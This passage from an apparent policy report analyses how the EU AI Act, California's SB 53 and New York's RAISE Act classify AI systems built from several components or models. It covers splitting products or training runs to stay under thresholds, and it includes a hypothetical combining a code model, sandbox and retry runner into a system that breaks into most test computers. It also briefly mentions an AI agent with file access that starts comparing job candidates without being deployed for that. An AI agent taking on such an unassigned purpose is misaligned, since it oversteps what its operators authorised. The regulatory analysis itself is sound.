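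The filter doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, whichever condition the system meets. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or performance at work. All AI systems involve automated processing, so whether a system profiles people depends on the data and the aim. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because profiling involves a prediction, assessment or judgement. The person profiled need not be the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that compares recruitment decisions with earlier ones could meet condition (c), but the filter doesn't apply because the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

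Before selling an exempt system, the provider must record the system's intended purpose, why it falls within a listed use, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Annex VIII, as the European Union (2024) first adopted it, required the provider to state the condition in the database entry, summarise the grounds for relying on it, and list the member states where the system was available. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed the summary and the list but kept the condition.

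Digital-rights groups fought to keep the registration. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by several of them, argues that the shorter entry makes it harder for researchers and affected people to check how companies classify their systems. The provider's file still contains the full reasoning, and national authorities can request it. An outsider who suspects a company of splitting a system can see that it has registered a parser as a preparatory tool, but the company no longer has to explain why in the entry.

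### Paragraph 90 and interconnected agents

Paragraph 90 repeats that some components lose the exemption, but in broader terms than paragraph 75. A component can't use the exemption if it belongs to a complex system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision in a high-risk use, or if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second exclusion has no condition about purpose or influence, whereas paragraph 75 covers agents only if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

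The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include an interview scheduler that works with a company's calendar tools, since it has no part in selecting candidates. Suppose an agent replaces the calendar tools and the scheduler negotiates times with it. Under paragraph 75, the scheduler stays exempt because the linked actions serve only logistics. Under the wording of paragraph 90, it becomes high-risk because it is now part of an interconnected agentic system, although its effect on applicants has not changed.

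Paragraph 75 is probably the better guide. Paragraph 90 ends with a reference to paragraph 72, which is about the meaning of "natural persons", so the Commission almost certainly meant paragraph 75. When a sentence refers back to a rule, the rule's conditions normally still apply. Article 6(3) doesn't mention agents. Freshfields include the condition of material influence when they explain the restriction, though they leave it out of their closing summary. However, the Commission's instruction to read the filter narrowly would give a cautious authority some support for the broad reading. Until the wording is settled, the provider of a procedural agent should document each linked action and show that none feeds into an assessment of a person.

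Even under the broad reading, the filter matters only within a listed use, so paragraph 90 can't make an agent that books business travel a high-risk system.

### A hiring product from one company

Suppose one company sells four AI components for hiring. A CV parser converts CVs into structured fields. A skills extractor matches the contents to a standard list of skills. A ranker compares applicants with the job description and puts them in order. An interview summariser turns each interview recording into a page of notes. The company gives each component its own name and licence and claims the filter for all except the ranker.

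Looked at alone, the parser has a good claim. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications, but the European Commission regards converting file formats as preparatory. It also exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d), which is the one for preparatory tasks.)

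The skills extractor could be preparatory or high-risk, depending on what it does. Sorting degrees into standard categories without weighting them is preparatory, while producing "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" is high-risk. An extractor that records "Python" because the word appears in the CV is preparatory. If it infers from past projects that the applicant is an advanced programmer, it is evaluating a person from personal data, which is profiling.

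The ranker is high-risk on any reading. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that gives recruiters scores and rankings they are free to override. That tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

The interview summariser is the hardest to classify. Tools that only present facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may be outside the listed use. But a summary concerns a particular candidate, and choosing what to leave out involves judgement. Notes that describe someone as "a confident communicator" contain an evaluation. The appliedAI Institute assigned only transparency duties to the note-drafting assistant in its example, but it wrote before the draft appeared. That assistant used data from the screening and video modules, which under paragraph 75 would now count against treating it that way.

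Once the company connects the components, the separate answers matter much less.

| Component | Used alone | In the connected product |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Exempt | Included, because the ranker reads its fields |
| Skills extractor | Exempt if it records stated skills, high-risk if it rates them | Included, because the ranker uses its list |
| Ranker | High-risk, with no exemption | High-risk |
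| Interview summariser | Unclear, but high-risk if it evaluates the candidate | Included if the hiring manager weighs the notes and the ranking together |

The company therefore has one high-risk system with four parts, regardless of their separate names and licences. It could exclude the summariser only if the notes did not affect the hiring decision, for instance because the employer files them as a record and nobody consults them before hiring.

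The same parser can still be exempt elsewhere. If a payroll department uses it to digitise old personnel files, with no ranker attached, its output isn't used in hiring decisions. The rating therefore applies to a particular configuration of components, and a parser's exemption in one product is not evidence that it should be exempt in another.

A company that drops the ranker can still exploit one gap. A searchable database of CVs is exempt, but a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches several sources and generates a shortlist is high-risk. Searching the database for "Python, five years' experience" also produces a shorter list of applicants. If the vendor supplies such queries ready-made, or sorts the results by how well they match, the database performs the ranker's function, and a rater should treat it as a ranker.

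### The same product from three companies

Now suppose company A makes the parser and the skills extractor, company B makes the ranker, and company C makes the summariser. Applicants experience the same process. Paragraph 75 does not require common ownership, so once an employer connects the components, they again form one high-risk system.

Ownership matters to how the components are classified before anyone connects them. The European Commission expects a provider to assess the intended use of its system before placing it on the market. Company A may have no idea then that a ranker will read its parser's fields, and the parser may be properly exempt. Or A may have designed the parser for B's ranker from the start. If A's manual explains how to connect the two, it documents the combined purpose. If the documents don't mention the connection, a rater needs other evidence that the products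 already formed a set. The AI Act has no test for this. Three other areas of law have tests for a similar problem, but those tests have no legal force under the Act, so a rater can use them only as a source of questions.

**Common control.** The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest online platforms, which it identifies partly by numerical thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to split its services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to get around those thresholds. AI products can be split in much the same ways, such as through separate licences, price lists and programming interfaces. The law also treats a parent company and the firms it controls as one undertaking. If the firms supplying the components have the same parent, a rater can treat them as one company without further inquiry. The test helps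 little if the firms are independent, and the ban applies only if a company meant to get around the thresholds, which a rater may be unable to prove.

**Close links.** British value added tax (VAT) law lets the tax authority treat businesses with different owners as one taxable person if their separation is artificial. A business must register for VAT once its taxable turnover passes a threshold, which has been £90,000 a year since April 2024, so its owners may gain by splitting it. For example, one spouse might run a pub's bar while the other runs its kitchen. In deciding whether the separation is artificial, the authority must consider how closely the owners are bound by financial, economic and organisational links. Since 1997 it has not had to prove that avoiding tax was a main reason for the split.

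The three kinds of link translate easily to software:

- Financial: does one firm fund another, or do they share the revenue from joint sales?
- Economic: do they serve the same customers, and would anyone buy one product without the others?
- Organisational: do they share managers, engineers, a support desk, test data or a release schedule?

A single link proves little, because ordinary suppliers also have some of these links. A parser company that earns a fifth of its revenue from B's customers is a supplier, but one that has no other customers and whose updates B's engineers schedule is closer to a department of B. The consequences don't carry over from tax law, where a direction takes effect no earlier than the date it is made, but tax law doesn't require proof of motive, and that suits a risk rating well.

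**Ease of assembly.** In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld, 7–2, a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms. The statute covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire a shot. One kit contained all the parts of a pistol, and a person who had never seen it before built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court held that such a kit is already a weapon under the statute, but left open the status of kits that need much more work. Under the rule, relevant factors include the time, skill, equipment and expense required, and whether any missing parts are easy to get.

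For A, B and C, the comparable measure is the work left to the customer. The three firms are selling a hiring system in kit form if they supply a ready-made connector that a personnel officer can switch on in an afternoon, but the employer is building the system itself if its engineers need two months to join the products. A test based on time alone would cover too much software, because programming interfaces are designed to make connection easy and a coding assistant can write a simple connector quickly. The pistol kit also contained every essential part and had an obvious use, so a rater should ask whether the set of components is complete and whether it has a plausible purpose outside the listed use.

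The tests lead to different results for three versions of the example.

| Relationship between A, B and C | Common control | Close links | Easy assembly | Before the employer connects anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of one parent that sell a suite with a connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | One system |
| Independent partners that share revenue and supply a connector | No | Yes | Yes | Probably one system |
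| Strangers whose products the employer joins in two months | No | No | No | Separate products |

The employer that combines the unrelated vendors' products still has one high-risk system, and the tests show only that the vendors did not create it.

### Who answers for the assembled system

Article 25 determines who carries the provider's duties when a system changes after its first sale. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission lists the three ways a distributor, user or other third party can become the provider: putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying a high-risk system, or changing the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

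If company B builds the other firms' components into its ranker and sells the result under its own name, B is the provider under the Act's ordinary definition. A and C are then suppliers, and Article 25(4) requires them to have a written agreement with B. If the employer combines the products for its own use, the employer is probably the provider, because it puts the combined system into service.

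*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) analyses a close parallel. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that uses it to turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even though the chat system is technically unchanged.

The answer is less clear if the employer starts with B's ranker, which B has already assessed as high-risk, and adds A's parser. It then depends on whether the addition is a substantial modification. This broadly means a change that affects the system's compliance or purpose and that the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee. In Schnurr's example, a retailer takes a tool for screening shop-floor applicants, uses it for internal promotions,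 feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. That is probably a substantial modification. Adjusting the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings may not be, although it can change who gets an interview. B can influence the result in advance by covering use with other firms' parsers in its assessment, in which case B probably remains the provider when a customer adds one.

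The 2026 amendment rewrote the duties of a company that stops being the provider in this way. The original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Company A could therefore sell its parser with such a statement and leave the employer with a provider's duties but without A's documents.

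Article 25(4) has no matching exception for disclaimers. The amendment leaves unclear how the two paragraphs fit together if A has excluded high-risk use and an employer integrates the parser anyway. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. Until then, an employer would be wise to have the agreement signed before it connects anything, because breaches of either paragraph can now lead to fines.

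Article 25 works least well where nobody has clearly assembled the system. Schnurr describes a hospital that links four separately assessed AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score affects the advice on anaesthetics and the alarm thresholds on the ward. The ward system informs decisions about beds and discharge. The vendor of the risk model recalibrates it on newer patients under a change plan that the assessment already covers. The scores now mean something slightly different, and the systems that use them may receive inputs outside their validated range. The four systems together now behave differently, although none of them has undergone a substantial modification.

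An AI agent with access to a company's files and tools may start comparing job candidates even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr finds the purpose-change rule poorly suited to this case because it depends on someone having chosen the new use. Another uncertain case is personnel staff asking a general assistant to summarise CVs. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where that threshold is set.

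Under Article 25, if none of the three partners with a shared connector puts its name on the suite, the duties are likely to fall on the employer, which knows least about the components. The Act has no equivalent of the joint controllers in data protection law, who share responsibility for one operation. A rater should find out who designed the connector and who markets the combination, since that firm is the most plausible provider.

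### Objections to the whole-system rule

The software industry's main complaint is that the draft makes developers responsible for what their customers do. The trade association BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the maker of a low-risk component could face high-risk duties because another company, further down the supply chain, has put it into a high-risk tool. The maker does not control that decision and may not know of it. BSA points out that Article 25 already assigns responsibility to the company that makes the change, and it wants paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 to match that article.

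This objection is weaker against paragraph 75 than against paragraph 90. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined configuration without identifying its provider, and the draft repeats Article 25's rules on when a third party becomes the provider. Together, these passages leave company A's parser exempt as sold and make the employer responsible for the system it built. Paragraph 90, however, classifies the component itself as high-risk once it is part of a complex system. That wording could apply to company A, and BSA is right to ask for a correction. One added sentence would limit the loss of the exemption to the provider of the combination and any supplier that intended its component for that combination.

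Article 25 can't entirely replace paragraph 75, because it deals with changes that third parties make to a system already on the market. It doesn't cover a company that divides its own hiring product into four modules. The Commission wrote paragraph 75 to prevent that kind of split, and BSA doesn't propose a rule for it.

BSA also considers the terms "genuinely separable", "contribute to a high-risk purpose" and "material influence" too vague to apply, and fears that the last could extend to an entire business process. Recital 53 partly addresses this fear, since the email server that delivers a shortlist is necessary to the process but doesn't affect the substance of the decision. The complaint about separability is harder to answer because the draft doesn't define it. Concerns about clarity also come from outside industry. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights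 organisation, asked for clearer provisions and warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. But if the Commission defined separability by a technical feature such as a separate interface, developers could evade the rules by adding that feature to every module.

Another objection is constitutional. BSA says the Commission should not make such fundamental changes through secondary guidance. The guidelines can't change the Act, and a court may reject them. That only partly answers the objection, because few companies will want to be the test case, and Freshfields expects the guidelines to shape market practice and supervisors' expectations even though they are not binding.

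EDRi, though not replying to BSA, objects that the Article 6(3) filter already gives providers considerable discretion to decide that their own systems are not high-risk. Weakening the whole-system rule would leave more modules to that self-assessment, while the public register contains less information about them.

### A checklist for drawing the boundary

The order matters, because a rater who starts with the filter may exempt modules one by one before noticing that they work together.

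1. **Map the connections.** List every model, tool, dataset and ordinary program, and record who supplies it, what it receives and where its output goes. Include handovers that a person makes by copying a file or a score.
2. **Identify the decision.** Name the decision about a person that the arrangement supports, and check whether Annex III lists that use. If it doesn't, the whole-system rule does not make the arrangement high-risk, though the separate route for regulated products may still apply.
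3. **Read what the suppliers have written.** Compare manuals, contracts, sales pages and technical documents. If they present the components as a set for a listed use, treat the set as one system.
4. **Trace the influence.** For each component, ask whether a different output could change the decision. Include every component for which the answer is yes, even if a person reviews the final result.
5. **Test what is left for separability.** Leave a component out if it is genuinely separable, someone puts it into service independently, and it doesn't contribute to the listed use.
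6. **Apply the filter to linked procedural or preparatory functions.** Check for profiling before looking at the four conditions. For agents, record whether the answer would change under the broad reading of paragraph 90.
7. **Look behind separate suppliers.** Check for common control, then for financial, economic and organisational links, and then for how much work the customer has to do. Use the answers to decide whether the vendors had already created a combined system.
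8. **Name the provider.** Find out whose name is on the combined system or who puts it into service, and whether a later change has moved the duties under Article 25. Obtain the written agreements with suppliers.
9. **Record the boundary and what would reopen it.** State why each excluded component is outside, and list the new connections, data sources and uses that would require a fresh decision.

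## Counting training compute when a system uses several models

Once a rater has decided which components belong to a composed system, any general-purpose models among them need a separate check. The EU, California and New York all sort such models into tiers partly by training compute, with a threshold that applies to each model. Whether several models that work as one system stay below the threshold depends on what each law counts toward it.

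### Why regulators start with compute

A provider can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. For a standard large language model, the estimate is roughly

> C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula and an alternative based on hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. A rater can check one against the other. By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 4,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would need about 29 days for the same work. If the provider rented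 the cluster for three months, the rater should ask what else ran on it.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider may rebut that presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on added safeguards to do so. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

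In *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 legal article, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because data quality, training methods and architecture also affect what a model can do. They add that some developers might stop training at the threshold, leaving their models more error-prone than necessary. A compute count also omits any gains a composed system gets from tools, memory and repeated attempts.

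Providers also report these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of verifying them. The EU guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

### What counts in the EU

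A provider must generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not count compute used for tests, for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, or for training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning.

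Merging combines the weights (trained parameters) of several models, for instance by averaging them. This takes almost no computation, but the provider must count the compute used to train all the merged models. If a new model starts from the weights of an old one, the provider must likewise count the compute used to train the old model.

The European Commission treats distillation differently. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "parent", which is usually larger. The provider need not count the parent's training compute toward the student's total, even though the student's abilities partly come from that training. Suppose a parent with 500 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates one trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about a third of the operations per token that training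 does, so this adds 10^24 FLOP to the student's total. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on the text adds another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about 1.2 × 10^24, or 4% of the parent's training compute. If the provider makes the text publicly accessible, it no longer has to count the generation, and the total falls to 1.8 × 10^23.

Another passage in the guidelines may limit this advantage. It treats development after the main training run, whether by the provider or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle rather than as a new model. It also lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to delimit. A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model might therefore have to treat the student as a version of the parent, with the same duties. The guidelines don't explain how this fits with the counting rule, so a rater should record who trained both models.

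An unrelated company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that their duties then normally cover only the modification. But a company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

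Under the one-third test, a model can exceed the threshold without anyone being responsible for it at that level. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but B added only 31% of A's compute, so B isn't the provider under the test, and A's model never reached the threshold. This can happen with any starting model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The test is only indicative, and B's work would count as A's if B acted on A's behalf. A rater who finds such a case should look at the contract between the companies and at who controls the weights.

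The guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute of separate models trained by affiliated companies. If several organisations develop one model for a consortium, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, and all the compute they use for the model is counted together. Companies can therefore split the count by training several models, but not by dividing the work on a single model.

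The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, because the amendment that delayed the high-risk duties left these rules on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The 10^25 threshold may change, as a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A higher threshold, such as the 10^26 that some researchers have recommended, would let each model in a system use more compute while staying below it.

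### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that developers count the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Act has no provision on distillation.

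California's Act also leaves unclear how a developer should count training compute for merged models. Suppose a developer averages the weights of models A, B and C. If the merged model is a modification of A, the developer counts A's training plus the averaging, but not the training of B and C. The averaging takes only a few hundred billion operations for models of 70 billion parameters. If the "original training run" means all the training that produced the final weights, all three runs count. This second reading suits the Act's purpose better, but the definition has no explicit rule on merging, unlike the EU guidelines.

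New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition now follows California's, so developers should count later fine-tuning as they do under California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

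Both states count affiliated companies together only when measuring revenue. A frontier developer has additional duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, so a large group can't avoid those duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But if a group's subsidiaries each train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, none of them has trained a frontier model, so the revenue test never applies.

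| Question | EU | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for one model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes, if the provider does it or has it done; one-third test for others | Yes | Yes, following California |
| Does the parent's training count in distillation? | No, but generating private data does | No provision | No, since the amendment |
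| Does the training of all merged models count? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Do affiliates' separate models add up? | No | No, only revenue does | No, only revenue does |

California may revise its definition soon. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the state's Department of Technology must assess it by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

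### Three specialist models, merged and routed

Suppose a company trains three language models, one each for programming, biology and law, in separate runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, then merges them into a single model. Under the EU guidelines, the merged model has a training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission.

The company then abandons the merger and keeps the three models separate. A scaffold routes each request to the right specialist model, and customers still see one product. No weights have been combined, so the company has three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and none reaches the threshold. The scaffold can also pass a biology answer to the programming model for further work.

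The American laws cover neither version, because 1.2 × 10^25 is far below 10^26. They would become relevant only if every figure were ten times larger.

| Arrangement | EU count | Count in California and New York with all figures ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate runs, merged | 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold | 1.2 × 10^26 or about 4 × 10^25, depending on how the law treats merging |
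| Three separate runs, routed | Three models of 4 × 10^24, all below | Three models of 4 × 10^25, all below |
| Shared base, then merged | 6 × 10^24, below | At most 6 × 10^25, below |

The last row is closer to engineering practice. Averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually produces a poor model, so engineers mostly merge models developed from the same base. Suppose the base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three specialist models built from it took another 10^24. Each specialist's total is 4 × 10^24, but the company trained the base only once, so the merged model should count as 6 × 10^24. Adding the three totals would count the base three times.

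A shared base can also bring the routed version above the threshold. Suppose the base takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and each of three specialists takes another 1.5 × 10^24. Each specialist alone counts as 8.5 × 10^24. But if one company developed all of them, the EU guidelines treat its work after the base run as part of one model's lifecycle and direct providers to monitor compute over that whole lifecycle. On that reading, the company has one model with 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could dispute this because the guidelines don't apply the lifecycle rule to parallel branches, but a rater can cite the lifecycle rule when asking for the combined figure.

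Routing can also take the models out of the lower tier. The Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but not if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. One of its examples of this exception is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If a product routed requests among specialists that were each this narrow, none of them would be a general-purpose model, even though the product could handle a wide range of requests. This argument is weak for ordinary language models, because a model that writes good programs can usually do much else. A rater can test whether a specialist is narrow by giving it tasks outside its field.

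The line between merging and routing is less clear in a mixture of experts. In this common architecture, a trained router inside the model sends each input to some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Developers normally train the router and experts together, and the whole run counts. If the company instead built such a model from its three finished specialists, it would be reusing existing weights, so the EU count would be at least 1.2 × 10^25. An outside program that chooses between the same three networks could give similar answers while leaving the count at 4 × 10^24 for each network.

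A rater should therefore record both the count for each model, which determines the legal tier, and the total for all models in the system, counting shared training once. The total shows that the highest single count understates the training behind the product. It doesn't show that the system is as capable as a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the three specialists may repeat much of the same learning and each answer may come from only one of them.

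### Four ways capability can outrun the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable than expected from its counted compute. All four have ordinary engineering uses.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training of a finished model. A developer could train a model to just below a threshold, then continue training and call the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable is 2%, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute,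 so the rule would not affect most small developers. However, they also cite evidence that some methods greatly improve performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, and the rule would not count these cases.

**Model reuse** means training a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation. They propose that regulators assume reuse can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 4 × 10^25, and each specialist in the routed example would pass the EU threshold on its own if it had learned from a larger model. The savings in the comparisons they cite vary widely. In one, the best distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. In another, a developer distilled a model with 50 times less compute. A fixed factor of ten would therefore be too high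 for some students and too low for others.

In **model expansion**, a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20–76% of the compute, and they think the compute count should reflect the saving. At the upper end, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what otherwise takes 10^25. The EU guidelines, published five months after their paper, partly address this by counting the compute used to train reused weights, but they add nothing for the saving.

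**Extra inference** spends more compute on each task after training. Researchers estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about 99% less training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They recommend that regulators take inference into account, but a threshold would need to define what to count. Total inference grows with the number of customers, so counting it would rate a popular translation service above a rarely used hacking tool. The compute a system can spend on one task, which the scaffold's settings often determine, is a better measure of what the system can do.

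Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates of compute savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings. The estimates are more useful for deciding when to test a system than for correcting its official training compute count. Part of their legal analysis concerns a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and finds no duty that depends on inference compute. The definitions in California and New York also count only training. Ansari considers training thresholds a useful first screen and classifies, by readiness, twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. None would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and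 people who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. A second rater checked only seven of the twenty classifications and agreed with five, so the readiness scores are approximate. Most of these measures would be difficult for someone rating a system to rely on, because they need the cooperation of whoever runs it, who may be the party that split it.

### What happened with chip export limits

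Export controls on AI chips show how a manufacturer responds to a published numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The main restriction covered only chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data-transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes.

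Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600. Nvidia then openly and lawfully offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a transfer rate of 400. The slower connections made the A800 less suitable for large clusters, but each chip could calculate as fast as an A100.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition and added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The Bureau said buyers could otherwise combine many smaller chips to equal a restricted one.

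Density works against splitting because a chip cut into equal parts keeps the same density. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If a manufacturer divided it into three, each part would score 1,664 and remain under control. If it were divided into four, each part would score 1,248 and fall below the minimum of 1,600. The rule therefore determines how finely a manufacturer must divide a design to escape, but it does not add up the chips that a buyer connects. Ansari makes the related criticism that the export controls rely on someone being able to stop buyers from aggregating weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so.

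Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was again just below the limits. The 2023 rule had a second set of limits for weaker chips, covering those that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. It also had very fast memory, which is valuable for running trained models but was not covered by either measure. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

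This is good evidence that a company will design products around a threshold when a large market depends on it. It is weaker evidence about splitting, because Nvidia reduced particular specifications rather than selling one chip as several. Chips are also easier to check than training runs, because a regulator can measure a chip but usually has to rely on the developer's account of a training run. None of the three AI laws has an equivalent of performance density. For a composed system, the closest measure is the total training compute of its models, which stays the same however many models the developer divides it between.

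## Deriving a tier from what is known about the components

Total training compute doesn't show what a composed system can do. By this stage a rater has a system boundary, some compute figures and a rating for each component, and would like to derive a tier for the whole system before paying for tests. A formula for this is called a composition rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act makes each provider manage the risks of its own system, but that no instrument explains how to combine the providers' risk assessments when their agents delegate work to each other. Existing composition rules come from voluntary frameworks and other fields.

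### Four rules applied to one system

In these formulas, tiers run from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), and t₁ to tₙ are the tiers of the components.

> Highest tier: T = max(t₁, …, tₙ)
>
> Sum: T = the lowest tier whose budget covers r₁ + … + rₙ
>
> Highest tier plus connections: T = min(3, max(t₁, …, tₙ) + c)
>
> Measured tier: T = the tier that corresponds to E

In the sum rule, r is a component's risk points, and each tier has a budget of points. In the connection rule, c is the number of connections whose type is on a published list of risky types. E is the effective capability of the assembled system.

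Suppose a scheme rates products by the share of test computers they can break into, with one submitted attack per computer. Below 10% is tier 1, 10% to 50% is tier 2, and anything higher is tier 3. A developer has three components. A code model writes a working attack in 5% of attempts. A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the target computer, runs a program and reports whether it broke in. A job runner repeats a request up to 60 times and stops when another program reports success. All three components are in tier 1, because the code model succeeds only 5% of the time and the other two can't break into anything by themselves. Once connected, they can break into about 95% of the test computers if the attempts are independent, which puts the combined system in tier 3.

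| Rule | Calculation | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier | max(1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of test scores | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5, within the tier-1 budget of 10 | 1 |
| Sum of tier numbers, capped at 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Highest tier plus connections | 1 + 1, if the list includes "runs code that a model wrote" | 2 |
| Measured tier | 95% | 3 |

Adding tier numbers gives the right answer by luck, since it would also put any three tier-1 office tools in tier 3. The connection rule comes closer for a better reason, but its answer depends on what the list happens to include.

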